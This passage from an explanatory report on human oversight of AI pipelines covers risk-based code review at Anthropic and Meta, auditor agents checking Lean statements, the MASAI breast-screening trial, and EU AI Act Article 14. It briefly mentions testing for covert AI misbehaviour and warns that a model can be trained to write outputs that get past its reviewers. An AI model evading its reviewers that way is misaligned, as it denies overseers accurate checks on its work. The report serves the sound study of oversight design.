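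Anthropic now sells a version of its process. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the tool reads a policy file in the customer's repository, applies the strictest rule that fits a change, and counts the approvals still needed. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends most customers first run the tool in observe-only mode. An insurer could test a new threshold the same way, recording what the pipeline would have decided while people continue to make the decisions.

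*RADAR at Meta* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, reports that Meta's risk-based review system, RADAR, reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000, with one-fiftieth of the incident rate of code that people reviewed. Much of that gap probably reflects how RADAR sorts changes rather than how well it reviews them, because a risk-based system should leave the dangerous changes to people. Meta could compare RADAR with human reviewers on similar changes by having people review a random sample of those RADAR would otherwise merge.

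*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (August 2026) makes the general case for sorting actions by risk. If every action gets the same depth of review, the human workload grows with the number of actions until reviewers skim or the queue stalls. The experimental support is thin. The 15% gain mentioned earlier came from a test of spotting covert misbehaviour, and the monograph's author, Stephanie Jarmak, has not measured whether escalation rules save attention in her own group of agents.

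Jarmak's practical advice is more useful than the statistics. Each escalation should name the person who decides, the evidence, the available options, and the reason the system can't decide alone. It should also state what stops while the case waits. If an agent keeps working, the rejection may arrive after other work already depends on the rejected action, but if every agent stops, one doubtful case holds up unrelated work. The insurer would therefore pause the disputed letter and any payment linked to it, but not the customer's other claims. Jarmak also recommends testing the system with a real rejection before relying on it, to confirm that the named person can stop the action.

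### Auditor agents in mathematics

In mathematics, the scarce reviewers are specialists. Mathematicians increasingly write theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The computer can confirm that a proof establishes the Lean statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original theorem. Mei and Douglas (2026) address this problem in *Beyond LLM Judge* while translating a large reference work on mathematical functions.

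The system applies three kinds of check. Language models compare the Lean statement with the original, partly by translating the Lean version back into English. An ordinary program tests formulas at sample points. Another looks for empty statements, such as those that are trivially true because their assumptions contradict each other. A failure in any check blocks automatic acceptance.

An agent corrects simple problems such as a wrong sign and runs the checks again. It sends everything else to a list for human review. Auditor agents then go through the list using the experts' written guidelines. They fix the remaining easy cases and leave the hard ones for an expert, with added analysis and suggestions. Any statement they edit has to pass the checks again. Only a person can accept a statement that fails, for example because the original contains a misprint.

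The checks catch more errors than a single model does, but they also flag more correct statements. Here are the results alongside those of GPT-5.5 judging each statement alone:

| Test set | Wrong among accepted, combined checks | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Correct statements flagged, combined checks | Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
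| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The one-sided filter for proofs described earlier has the opposite priority, since it is designed to avoid losing valid work. Mei and Douglas accept the false alarms because auditor agents can deal with many of them. They say the auditors greatly reduce experts' work, but their experiments measure the checks, not how much time the auditors save or how often the auditors mistake a hard case for an easy one.

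Requiring edited statements to pass again is a good safeguard, but repeated attempts weaken it, as they do when a drafting model can retry. In the undergraduate set, 14 of 204 incorrect statements (about 7%) passed. At that rate, if the results were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one of ten different wrong versions would pass.

The results also support giving verifiers different tools. In the graduate set, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that the dataset had labelled correct, and experts found a defect in every one. In one case, the Lean version faithfully translated a false theorem. All the language-model judges accepted it, but the numerical check found a counterexample.

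### One or two readers in breast screening

Breast screening used human tiebreaks long before language models existed. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a joint discussion settles disagreements about whether to call the woman back. Double reading catches cancers that one reader misses, but every mammogram must be read twice, even though most of the women are healthy.

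The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI risk scores could determine which scans need a second reader. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans.

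Hernström and colleagues reported the workload and detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
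| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings than under double reading and found 29% more cancers, or one cancer for every 181 readings instead of one for every 419. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the second reader well and how much from the marks on the scans.

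Interval cancers are the nearest equivalent to shared errors, although some weren't visible at the screening. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit was below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the result shows that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths.

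This is much stronger evidence than any of the coding figures, because chance decided which process each woman's scan went through. But the insurer can't simply copy the result:

- A person read every scan, so coverage was zero. The trial tested a choice between one reader and two, and provides no evidence about accepting cases that nobody reads.
- Mammograms are standardised images, and the trial used one AI system and one type of X-ray machine. The insurer's policies, customers and drafting model all change.
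- The readers were trained specialists with considerable experience of the same task.
- Follow-up revealed many of the missed cancers within two years. A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refuses may never find out.

Screening also differs in that tumours don't adapt to what radiologists overlook, whereas training can teach a model to write letters that get past its reviewers.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

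Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
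- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The article does not require a person to approve every output, so a pipeline that escalates only some cases could comply. But it would be hard to argue that reviewers can override the system effectively if they have ten seconds for each case or see a payment only after it has gone out.

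The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. An organisation may act on a match only if at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This stricter rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

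The word "separately" matters because two people can make the same error, just as two verifiers can. Two officers who see the same blurred image beside the same high match score could easily both confirm a false match.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law took effect that July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not household insurance, so Article 14 probably won't apply to the insurer's letters about burst pipes.
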